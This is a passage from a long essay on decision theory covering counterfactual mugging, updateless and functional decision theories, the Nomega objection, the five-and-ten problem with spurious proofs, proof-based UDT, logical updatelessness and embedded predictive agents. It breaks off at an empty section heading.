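The simplest argument for paying is that the agent would have accepted Omega's terms if she had heard them before the toss. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offered an everyday parallel. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a prize of $10,000, and only two remain, one of them the winner. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for his $100. Another reader thought you owed it to him, and someone else added that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it.

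However, Bob has spent $100 on your behalf and you will want to keep him as a friend, whereas Omega has spent nothing and will never come back. The story also doesn't say whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had thought you wouldn't repay him. Without that condition, your willingness to repay didn't earn you the chance of winning.

Other readers appealed to regret. If the coin had landed heads and Omega told you that you would have received $10,000 had it not predicted your refusal to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, and if you want to be, you should pay when the coin lands tails.

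The last step of the argument is the weak one. Nesov's agent plays only once, so she doesn't need to pay to preserve a useful habit. It may be true by definition that anyone who refuses on tails was never a payer, but she can admit this, and even regret it, without seeing any reason to hand over $100 now.

Refusers can also appeal to a principle that *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls Could-Have-Done-Better. It forbids choosing an act when you can identify an alternative that you know would leave you better off. The dominance argument for two-boxing relies on the same principle, and one-boxers answer it by saying that if they took both boxes, box B would probably be empty. A payer has no such reply, because the coin has landed tails whatever she decides. Someone can therefore consistently take one box and refuse to pay Omega, as a TDT agent does.

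Complying looks worse when Omega asks for more. In one reader's version, Omega would have revealed how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but on tails it asks you to murder 15 people. Someone replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met such an Omega. But we can imagine a world where Omega has long kept such promises. The policy calculation then sets no upper limit on what Omega can ask of you after tails, as long as the gain on heads is larger.

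### Being a payer and having a reason to pay

Suppose the agent hears about the game before Omega examines her and expects to refuse on tails. She would pay up to $4,950 for a pill that would make her pay on tails, much as a CDT agent would pay for the one-boxing contract. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, calls this dynamic instability, and defenders of updateless theories count it against CDT and EDT.

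Critics reply, as they did to the contract, that being irrational can be advantageous. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of a man with an embarrassing secret. If someone blackmails him, he does better by paying hush money than by exposing the blackmailer, since exposure would also reveal the secret. A blackmailer who knows this has good reason to threaten him. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose them both, nobody would blackmail him. But even if he wishes he were like that, he has no reason to ruin himself once he has been threatened.

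Someone who favours updateless theories will probably say that the victim should expose the blackmailer too, so the example won't persuade her. But it shows that the step from "I should want to be a payer" to "I should pay" needs an argument. The value of the pill isn't such an argument, because after tails Omega's forecast no longer affects the agent's winnings.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* points out that it is also only a conjecture that updateless agents would keep their own theory. Its author knows of no tiling theorem for UDT, which would show that an agent using it preserves its desirable properties when it modifies itself (Demski discusses such theorems in *Understanding Trust*). The author also suspects that an agent who starts out ignorant enough would replace UDT by mistake. If so, updateless theories may not pass the test that their supporters use against CDT and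 EDT.

### Paying not to know

An agent who updates may also want to avoid information. Suppose Omega offers to take a binding answer from the agent before revealing how the coin landed. An EDT agent who doesn't yet know the result agrees to pay on tails, because agreeing is worth $4,950 on average. If she hears "tails" first, she refuses, and because Omega predicts this refusal, she would have received nothing on heads. She would therefore pay up to $4,950 to keep Omega from telling her the result before she answers. The same problem arises with the blindfold in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

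Paying to remain ignorant can be sensible when other people respond to what you know. A bank clerk may prefer not to know the combination of the safe, because a robber who is aware of her ignorance has no reason to threaten her. She can judge the value of information correctly and still prefer ignorance, because she wants to change how the robber behaves. The EDT agent has a similar reason to pay, since it wants to change how Omega behaves.

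The updateless agent has the advantage of getting the $4,950 without having to avoid information. Soto had described a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not updating. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because learning something doesn't stop her from doing what her past self would have wanted. An agent choosing her future character before the toss should count this practical benefit, but it doesn't give somebody who has already heard "tails" a further reason to pay.

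### A mugging in which payers always win

A symmetric version of the problem removes the payer's loss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
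| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third row has the same payoffs as paying in Nesov's original problem, and the second row has those payoffs with the sides of the coin swapped. The symmetric mugging therefore amounts to two original muggings on one toss, and an agent who always pays accepts both. A refuser rejects each because the other outcome isn't real, and ends up $9,900 behind the payer however the coin lands.

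This is a good argument that what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way can sometimes matter. But it gives less support to paying in the original problem. In this variant the agent receives the $10,000 in the actual world, so she can have a reason to pay without caring about any other world.

Suppose an EDT agent sees heads. Let *a* be the probability that she would have paid on tails if she pays now, and *b* the probability that she would have paid on tails if she refuses now. Paying is better by

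$10,000 × (a − b) − $100,

so she pays if *a* is more than one percentage point above *b*. She has updated on heads and gives no weight to money she would have had on tails. In the original mugging, the same agent refuses, since the only $10,000 on offer was for heads.

One participant in the forum discussion thought it would be unprincipled to care about the other outcome only when the two sides can help each other. An EDT agent doesn't need a special rule for this, though. She treats her act as evidence about Omega's forecast in both games, but the forecast still affects her winnings only in the symmetric one. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the difference in terms of bargaining. In the original game, the agent who would have seen heads has nothing to offer the one who sees tails, so they can't make a deal.

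The EDT agent's solution can fail because she sees something different on heads and on tails, so her response to one may be poor evidence of her response to the other. If *a* and *b* differ by less than a percentage point, she refuses on both heads and tails and gets nothing, while an agent who chooses a complete policy still collects $9,900. A CDT agent refuses whatever the values of *a* and *b*, for the same reason that she takes both boxes. The symmetric mugging therefore gives one-boxers a further reason to reject CDT and some reason to choose policies, but it doesn't show that they should give up $100 for the sake of a world that isn't real.

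### Why should heads still count?

Someone who doesn't already follow UDT needs a reason to act as it recommends. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023) distinguishes four possible reasons, which justify paying in different circumstances.

An agent might make the general commitment described earlier, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Stastny calls an agent who has made this commitment by the standards of a theory X a follower of "Son of X". If Omega made its prediction before she committed, Son of CDT refuses to pay, but Son of EDT can still pay, because her commitment is evidence about what Omega predicted. Neither theory gives a reason to pay to an agent who was "born into" the problem, meaning that she meets Omega before committing to anything.

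She might instead care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. Paying $100 here then gets somebody there $10,000. This reason to pay applies even to an agent born into the problem, provided she thinks it likely enough that a world exists where she was born into the heads side. It doesn't apply under CDT, because her payment has no causal effect on that world.

Since Nesov's coin is deterministic, the agent would have to care about a world she knows is merely hypothetical for paying to be rational. She may care about it, but it is hard to see why rationality would require her to. If she does care, paying isn't a sacrifice, and she and the refuser differ over what they value, not how to choose.

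Another reason to pay is that the agent might be Omega's simulation, as discussed earlier. Stastny adds two complications. Omega might use a simplified model that behaves differently from her, or it might simulate someone who makes decisions as she does but has different aims. If she wants paperclips and the simulation wants staplers, neither has a reason to help the other, so a CDT agent no longer has a reason to pay.

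Finally, she might adopt UDT directly because every other theory seems to fail somewhere. Stastny thinks the main support for this argument is that updating theories have trouble with anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that you exist or find yourself in a particular position.

Beauty, an EDT agent, can bet on a fair coin on Sunday before she goes to sleep. Experimenters wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell which awakening it is. Each time she wakes, they offer her another bet. The stakes can be set as follows:

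| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| Bets on waking | Loses $19 | Wins $6 twice |
| Total | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to her on average. On one common view of how to update, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. She also expects to make the same choice each time she wakes, so she values accepting the later bets at

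2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19 ≈ $1.67.

She accepts everything and is certain to lose $2.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) denies that this shows a mistake in how the agent updates. If she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she never gets to choose the whole plan. When she wakes, she believes that tails is more likely, and she has no reason to decide as though it were still Sunday. DiGiovanni compares this with the view that an agent should commit to paying Omega if she gets the chance, but shouldn't pay if she was born into the problem. On that view, the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", so it gives her no reason to pay.

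DiGiovanni admits that he can't refute someone who takes as a basic principle that acts must be best according to the prior. But he thinks an argument from sure losses should do more than show that people who accept this principle will reject updating. His reply also applies to the symmetric mugging. Someone who refuses there does worse than someone who pays, however the coin lands, but if she never had a chance to choose for both outcomes at once, he could say that neither refusal was a mistake.

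A commenter on DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that agents who update would often have reason to make themselves updateless. Most agents would then descend from agents that had done so, and if updating were correct, almost nobody would reason correctly, which would be strange. DiGiovanni can answer that a way of choosing isn't correct just because most agents use it. Similarly, an agent may benefit from being thought irrational, but that doesn't make it rational to carry out a ruinous threat.

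Dai himself is unsure whether people should pay Omega. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) treats this question as part of the problem of indexical values, the first of several open problems he lists. People with indexical values care specially about themselves, in the position they are in, and not just about how the world goes. For example, someone who has seen tails may want money for herself and not care about a counterpart who saw heads. UDT implicitly assumes that agents don't have such values, but people seem to have them.

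### A predictor who rewards refusers

Even an agent who wants to follow her prior may not know whether that means paying. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined an opposite predictor called Nomega (originally "No-mega"). Nomega doesn't ask you for anything. It works out whether you would have paid Omega on tails, then gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the agent must settle on a policy before she knows which predictor she will meet. Let p be the probability that it is Nomega and 1 − p the probability that it is Omega. Being a payer is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and being a refuser is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better when

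p < 4,950/14,950 = 99/299,

which is about 33%. A reader who did this calculation with stakes of 10 to 1, instead of Nesov's 100 to 1, found a threshold of 9/29, or about 31%. The threshold is well below one half because Omega rewards payers only on heads, while Nomega rewards every refuser it meets. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid out only on heads, the threshold at Nesov's stakes would be 49.7%.

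The obvious reply is that the agent has met Omega, not Nomega, and can be nearly certain of this once Omega appears and explains the game. But this reply relies on updating, so a critic will ask why she may use the fact that Omega has appeared but not the fact that the coin landed tails. If she may use neither, she should pay only if her prior made Omega slightly more than twice as likely as Nomega.

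Yudkowsky instead replied that he would have no reason to suspect that refusing Omega might be rewarded unless he knew about Nomega, so he would get Nomega's money only if Nomega asked what he would do if he knew about it. An updateless agent can plan to refuse Omega whenever she has evidence that Nomega is around. But this plan doesn't help her if Nomega rewards people for what they would do without that evidence.

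Defenders also argue that imaginary predictors cancel out. For every Nomega who might reward refusers, there could be another being who rewards payers without asking them for anything. If the agent has no reason to expect one more than the other, she can ignore both and consider only Omega. This is reasonable if her prior is balanced in this way, but UDT doesn't guarantee that it is. Before she met Omega, she may have had no reason to treat Omega differently from the other imaginary predictors.

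Her decision therefore depends on what she is supposed to forget:

| Standpoint | Knows Omega's rules | Knows the coin landed tails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present beliefs | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Present beliefs without the toss | Yes | No | Pay |
| Beliefs before she heard of Omega | No | No | Depends on which predictors she thought likely |

In Nesov's version, the agent never occupied the second standpoint, because she learned of the game and the result together. That standpoint is a hypothetical state in which she knows everything she knows now except the result. One participant in a later discussion agreed that, strictly speaking, UDT aims to set aside *all* her knowledge, but defended keeping her knowledge of Omega because this makes the problem tractable. That is a sensible way to analyse a thought experiment, but it doesn't explain why a real agent should be bound by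 beliefs she never had.

### How early a standpoint, and how good a prior?

If the agent uses beliefs she really held, she has to decide how far back to go. As a child she knew less and may have been seriously mistaken. She might have been brought up to believe that a god would punish anyone who paid strangers because of a coin toss. If she now follows the policy that was best by her childhood beliefs, she will refuse to pay Omega, even if she is sure that no such god exists.

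*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* makes this objection with a story about lizards. Suppose an agent's prior gives her a 50% chance of being on Earth and a 50% chance of being in Lizard World. The lizards admire people who update, and reward her if her policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, she refuses on Earth, even after learning that she isn't in Lizard World and never will be.

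We can't simply rule out such priors, because an agent who has to learn what kind of world she lives in must start by giving some probability to a very wide range of possibilities, many of them bizarre. If she keeps acting on this prior, the bizarre possibilities can still influence her choices after the evidence has ruled them out. UDT is usually said to pay Omega because writers assume a prior that matches the story, with a fair coin, an honest Omega and nothing else that matters. Real agents would have to learn that they were in such a story, and updateless agents don't automatically act on what they learn.

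The same essay imagines that Omega returns every week and asks the agent for another $100, each time because of the *same* toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that she would pay on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so an agent who pays once by UDT's reasoning will pay forever. After two years, she has paid $10,400 and is still certain to receive nothing. Many people who would pay the first time will feel that at some point she should accept that the coin landed tails.

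One possible compromise is to update after a delay. Under a condition the essay calls Eventual Learning, the agent always judges by her beliefs at some earlier time, but that time keeps moving forward, so she eventually takes every fact into account. Suppose she judges by what she believed a year ago. She pays Omega for a year after the toss, which costs her about $5,200, and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, she would keep paying, since her beliefs from a year ago would never include the latest result. The one-year delay is arbitrary, though, and the essay presents the condition to show what UDT lacks, not as a requirement of rationality.

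A defender of UDT can reply that, by the agent's own prior, every departure from UDT makes her worse off on average, so she departs from the best local choice only when she has a good reason. The essay answers that the prior gives her a good reason only if the prior itself is good. In Nesov's problem, for instance, paying is the better plan as long as the probability of heads was above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose the agent thought that heads had a 50% chance, but careful study of the coin would have shown that the chance was only 0.1%. At 0.1%, a policy of paying loses $89.90 on average. If she discovers this after the coin lands tails, it would be odd for her to pay because of a calculation she now knows was wrong.

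An updateless agent can deal with some errors of this kind in advance. If she realised that the coin might be biased, her policy could be to pay only if she found no evidence of bias. But she can't plan for possibilities that never occurred to her, and Soto doubts that it is even well defined what an updateless agent should do after a radically new insight. Meacham would have her use the probabilities she ought to have had with no evidence. This avoids her personal mistakes, but someone would have to specify those probabilities.

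The essay also argues that people don't know exactly what their priors are. It imagines designers who want an AI system to follow UDT using the human prior, but can't tell which of two candidates that is. They would surely want the system to find out and act on the answer, especially if using the wrong prior would be catastrophic. The essay suggests that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. On this view, people should be updateless about some things and not others, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for telling which.

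Soto thinks there may be no simple rule of this kind. Theories can be updateless about some facts and not others, so there are infinitely many positions between UDT and ordinary updating. The choice matters most when several agents try to anticipate one another. In the game of Chicken, two players can each insist or give way, and both suffer badly if both insist. A player who waits to see what her opponent does and gives way if he insists encourages him to insist. Each player therefore has a reason to commit to insisting before learning anything about the other. If each expects the other to give way, both commit to insisting and both suffer badly.

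Some people have suggested that superintelligent AI systems would avoid such conflicts by being updateless. Soto argues that updatelessness could make the conflicts worse, because each system would act on whatever it happened to believe when it fixed its policy. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can learn and plan to use what it learns. But the agent's prior determines how much new information affects its choices, and agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

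In the discussion under Dai's post, a researcher more optimistic about UDT argued that the choice of prior has to be partly subjective, because no prior does best in every possible world. Dai said he would find that answer unsatisfying. It is also awkward for a payer, because two agents with the same knowledge and goals could then give Omega different answers without either making a mistake.

Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and he sees Counterfactual Mugging as an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer. He is more confident that we should build AI systems that pay. Someone who refuses to pay can agree with that, because the designers would choose before the coin lands.

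## What does it mean to suppose that your own procedure had chosen otherwise?

FDT agents, and updateless agents on the logical reading, compare options by supposing that their own decision procedure returned each one in turn. At most one of these suppositions can be true. To build such an agent, someone would have to say what the false ones mean, and nobody has a general answer.

Suppose that an agent's procedure is a deterministic program that returns "one box" when given the facts of Newcomb's problem. The statement that it returns "two boxes" on those facts is then false in the way that "6288 + 1048 = 7363" is false, and rearranging the boxes or the money wouldn't make it true. If the agent knows what her program returns and asks what two-boxing would have earned her, she is reasoning from a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, which is called the principle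 of explosion. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false, Q must be true. She can therefore derive both that box B would have been empty and that it would have been full.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some suppositions of this kind still seem to make sense. Computer scientists can describe how encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose answers are easy to check were also easy to solve). That description would presumably still seem right after somebody proved that P and NP differ, even though formal logic would then support the opposite description equally well.

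Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT's rule with an operator called "true", which would adjust the agent's probabilities to represent a world where a given mathematical sentence holds. They admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they give the agent a dependence graph and use Pearl's do operator instead. This makes the calculation consistent, but the difficulty is now in drawing the graph's arrows, which somebody has to do before the agent can start.

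A method for drawing them would need to recognise the agent's algorithm even when someone has rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately scrambled it. It would also need to handle an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite the rest of the time. The hardest requirement would be to determine how changing the agent's output affects people who never run her algorithm and have only a rough model of her.

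Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT is no better off, since a deterministic CDT agent can also perform only one act and also chooses by imagining acts she won't perform. This is partly right. But a world in which her arm moved differently can be described consistently, even if it requires a brief exception to the laws of physics, while a world in which the same program returned a different output for the same input cannot. FDT therefore needs an account of supposition that CDT does not need.

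### The five-and-ten problem

It can be unclear what an untaken option would have led to, even when there is no predictor and the right choice is obvious. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent who can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. They use the example to isolate this confusion, not because they expect intelligent machines to choose wrongly.

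The agent and her universe are two short programs, A and U, and each can refer to the other's code:

- **U** pays $10 if A returns 10, and $5 if A returns 5.
- **A** spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if A returns 5, U pays x, and if A returns 10, U pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

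One would expect A to find no such proof and return 10. But if the search is long enough, A returns 5.

The argument relies on two facts about logic. The first is that an "if" statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any "if" statement with a false first part is true. The second is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that any formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S.

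Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, U pays $5, and if A returns 10, U pays $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. A's long search then finds the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U therefore pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false first part and is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses nothing but the code of A and U, so the formal system can carry it out too.
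6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps is mistaken, and the agent ends up with no false beliefs. P is true, but its second half is true only because A never returns 10, not because of what U would be if A did. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A longer search doesn't help, because it is only more likely to find the proof.

People sometimes have equally odd thoughts about options they reject. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, since she still ranks the $5 lower. The formal agent's absurd belief does harm because it is about the better option and stops the agent from taking it.

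*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, argues that an agent like this isn't maximising anything, because it is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their version is slightly rigged, because A takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what its options pay, starting with the shortest, and then take the better option. That agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is only a few lines long and so it finds that one first.

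The honest proof won't always be the shorter one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long, complicated computation that U must finish before it pays the $10. An honest proof has to work through that computation, but a spurious one can skip it by showing that U never reaches it, so the spurious proof may now be shorter. If U paid nothing after the computation, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

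The same post describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it is given. An adversary can make this agent take the $5 by choosing which proof to supply, without telling it anything false. Checking that a proof is valid therefore doesn't protect an agent whose own choice helps make the conclusion true.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains that the argument works only if the agent knows the order in which she searches for proofs. She must be able to infer from "a proof exists" that "I will find that proof before any rival". This inference can't always be available, because a parallel argument would then prove that she takes the $10, and the formal system would be inconsistent.

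### Would some uncertainty help?

Real agents are never completely sure what they will do, but Demski and Garrabrant think that this uncertainty often doesn't remove the problem. An agent who is 95% sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about the case in which she does. If her only doubt is about her hardware, she will connect unusual choices with hardware failures, as the EDT agent did in the Cosmic Ray problem.

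Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements doesn't remove the problem either. A logical inductor sets these probabilities like prices in a betting market. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how a trader in this market can keep betting that some option would turn out badly without losing money, because the agent avoids the option and the bet never settles.

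One remedy is to make the agent try every option occasionally, at moments she can't predict. This gives her real evidence about what each option leads to, and she will learn to take the $10. But she learns what happens when she does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when she does it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but if she stole habitually, she would not get the job.

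This remedy can cost a one-boxer her million. Suppose the predictor always foresees an agent's usual choice but not her experiments. If she usually takes one box, she gets $1,001,000 whenever an experiment makes her take both. She concludes that two boxes are better and switches, and from then on box B is empty. Her rare experiments with one box now earn nothing, so she never switches back.

### Searching for proofs safely

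In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein describe a more careful procedure called proof-based UDT. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, using an imaginary device called a halting oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she checks the policies one by one for a proof that adopting the policy leads to that outcome, and she adopts the first policy that has one.

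Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program. No policy provably earns $1,001,000, so the agent tries $1,000,000 next. There is a proof that returning "one box" earns this, because the copy would return "one box" too, so she takes one box. She doesn't need to be told where in the universe her copies are, since the proof already connects the copy's output to hers.

Starting with the best outcome protects her. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that she would not adopt some policy. By the principle of explosion, it would also prove that adopting this policy leads to the best outcome on her list. She would then adopt either that policy, which would make Peano arithmetic wrong, or one she had checked earlier that also provably leads to the best outcome. So if Peano arithmetic is sound, she gets the best outcome that it can prove some policy achieves.

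This guarantee covers an agent evaluating her own program, but not one advising others. For example, a program might always return "Low" in a setting where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Because the program provably never returns "Medium", there is also a proof that returning "Medium" would be worth 3. If the procedure checks "Medium" before "High", it names "Medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that logical implication may not be the right way to define "what would have happened". The procedure also needs outcomes that are provable in advance, which rules out most situations involving chance.

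Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the protection in explicitly, using a rule that Nesov devised. It has three steps:

1. If there is a proof that you won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that provably follows from taking it. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If the axioms are sound, the agent never carries out this step, because doing so would falsify a statement provable from them. Including the step therefore ensures that no proof that would trigger it exists.

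In Newcomb's problem, suppose there were a spurious proof that one-boxing earns $42, alongside the honest proof that it earns $1,000,000. Together they would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the first step would then make her take one box. So the spurious proof can't exist. The honest proofs give $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so she takes one. In general, Slepnev's agent takes whichever action the axioms prove to be best, provided they prove a payoff for every action.

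If the universe's program returns an average over the hidden condition or the coin, she can also prove that smoking and paying the mugger have the higher expected values, so she does both. As before, whoever writes the program has to decide what depends on her.

No real agent has a halting oracle. An earlier version of the model searched only for proofs up to a certain length, but Slepnev objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe's program determines. A bounded form of Nesov's rule can avoid spurious proofs if the agent searches far enough beyond the length of the genuine ones, so the designer has to know how long the genuine proofs are. Since the limit is part of the agent's own code, raising it may make the genuine proofs longer.

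Benson-Tilsen asks whether a less peculiar rule would work. His agents check possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, which they know, and record the first one they can prove. He shows that the only order that guarantees the best result, whatever the payoffs turn out to be, starts every action with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. An action that the agent provably won't take then looks like the best choice, so this has the same effect as Nesov's rule.

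He isn't happy with the result. The agent succeeds by sabotaging her own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that she would keep the rule if she could rewrite her program. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities, because an agent who immediately takes any action to which she gives probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

### A coin made of mathematics

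Omega could run Counterfactual Mugging with the thousandth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts you would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit is 9, so Omega asks for the $100.

Until someone does the calculation, the offer looks the same as before. Half of the ten digits are even, so being a payer seems worth $4,950. A payer can add that Nesov's original coin was deterministic too, and that in both cases she didn't know something that was already settled.

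But an agent who refuses to pay has a stronger case here than with a real coin. The world in which the coin landed heads isn't actual, but someone can describe it without contradiction and perhaps care about what happens there. Nobody can do that for a world in which the thousandth digit of pi is even, because such a world is impossible. It is therefore harder to see why the agent should give up $100 for its sake.

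The updateless theories don't settle the question, because they require the agent to set aside what she has *observed*, and a calculation isn't obviously an observation. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. An updateless agent with such a prior never thought that the digit might be even, so she refuses to pay. Slepnev's agent also refuses, because she can prove that paying is worth minus $100.

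To pay, an agent would have to judge as if she hadn't yet worked out the digit, although she easily could. But she must still know enough arithmetic to compare the policies, and enough about Omega's program to see that its forecast depends on her own program. Nobody has a principled way to decide which theorems she should use and which she should ignore. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of logical updatelessness and list it among the main open problems in decision theory.

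The same problem arises in cases that don't involve pi. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they consider equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. Alice gets a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by being accurate. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents because Bob says 50%. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever it is. Showing only low cards therefore costs her 50 cents a game on average, while always hiding costs 25 cents. A computer dealing these cards would normally use a pseudorandom generator, whose output is determined by calculation. If Alice set aside her observation of the card but still relied on mathematical facts, including the generator's output, she might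 show every low card and so let Bob infer that any hidden card was high.

### When more computing power hurts

The same gap causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a version called "agent simulates predictor", credits it to Drescher, and mentions a formal model by Slepnev. The predictor has a modest computer and predicts the agent's choice by reasoning about her program. The agent has a much more powerful computer and can run the predictor's entire calculation.

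Suppose she simulates the predictor. She then knows the forecast, and therefore what is in box B. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever box B contains, so she takes both. The predictor can work this out without running her program, because an agent who reasons this way will always take both boxes. It therefore leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000. An agent whose computer was too slow to run the simulation would have taken one box and received $1 million.

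The simulation has the same effect as making box B transparent. A UDT1.1 agent one-boxes when she sees the million because her policy covers every possible observation. But what she learns by simulating the predictor isn't an input to her program, so her policy doesn't cover it.

Dai's informal proposal for handling this is called UDT2. A UDT2 agent compares programs rather than policies, and programs may differ in what they calculate as well as in what they return. She spends a short time choosing a program and then runs it without reconsidering. If her first calculation is too short to reveal the forecast, but long enough to show that the predictor will reason about whichever program she picks, she picks one that takes a single box whatever it later calculates. In the pi version of the mugging, she can likewise pay if she settles on a paying program before calculating the digit.

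The proposal depends heavily on when she stops to choose. If she chooses too early, she may not yet understand that the predictor's forecast depends on her program. If she chooses too late, she already knows the forecast. The question of how early a standpoint to adopt arose earlier for observations, but here even an ideal prior doesn't help.

Choosing early can also force a worse deal on an opponent who predicts the choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, taken from Slepnev, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who has heard that UDT agents are superb predictors writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing. She gets less than the human even though she is the better predictor. She could avoid this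 by settling on a higher number before predicting anything, but if her opponent has already settled on 9, both get nothing.

### Agents that don't know which program they are

Some recent work tries to do without logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra binary digit. But AIXI acts on these environments from outside, like someone playing a video game.

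Meulemans and colleagues treat the agent as part of the universe it reasons about. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts what it will see next, and it learns about itself by watching what it does.

Such an agent doesn't know which program it is, so it doesn't have to suppose that a known program returned an answer other than its actual one. When it considers cooperating with a twin, it sets aside the universes in which it defects and looks at what happens in the rest. This is ordinary conditional probability, and it involves no contradiction as long as the agent assigns cooperating a nonzero probability.

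The preference for short programs also gives the agent a reason to expect others to behave as it does. A universe containing two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one containing two unrelated programs, so it starts with more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under their prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have some statistical connection, so the modeler doesn't have to specify one by hand.

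The agent gets evidence in this way, and Meulemans and colleagues say that it reasons in accordance with EDT. It cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so the same reasoning leads it to take one box. It should also give EDT's answers to the other two problems. It would smoke only if it already knew enough about itself that smoking gave it no further evidence of the lesion. In the counterfactual mugging, once it had seen tails, it would rule out every universe in which the coin landed heads and keep its $100.

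These agents' predictions provably converge on the truth if the true universe is among their hypotheses. That condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents of the same kind, each trying to predict the rest. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult the device itself. They also prove that the agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent that starts out convinced that taking the $10 would be a disaster could keep taking the $5 and never learn that it was wrong.

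### Planning for the worst case

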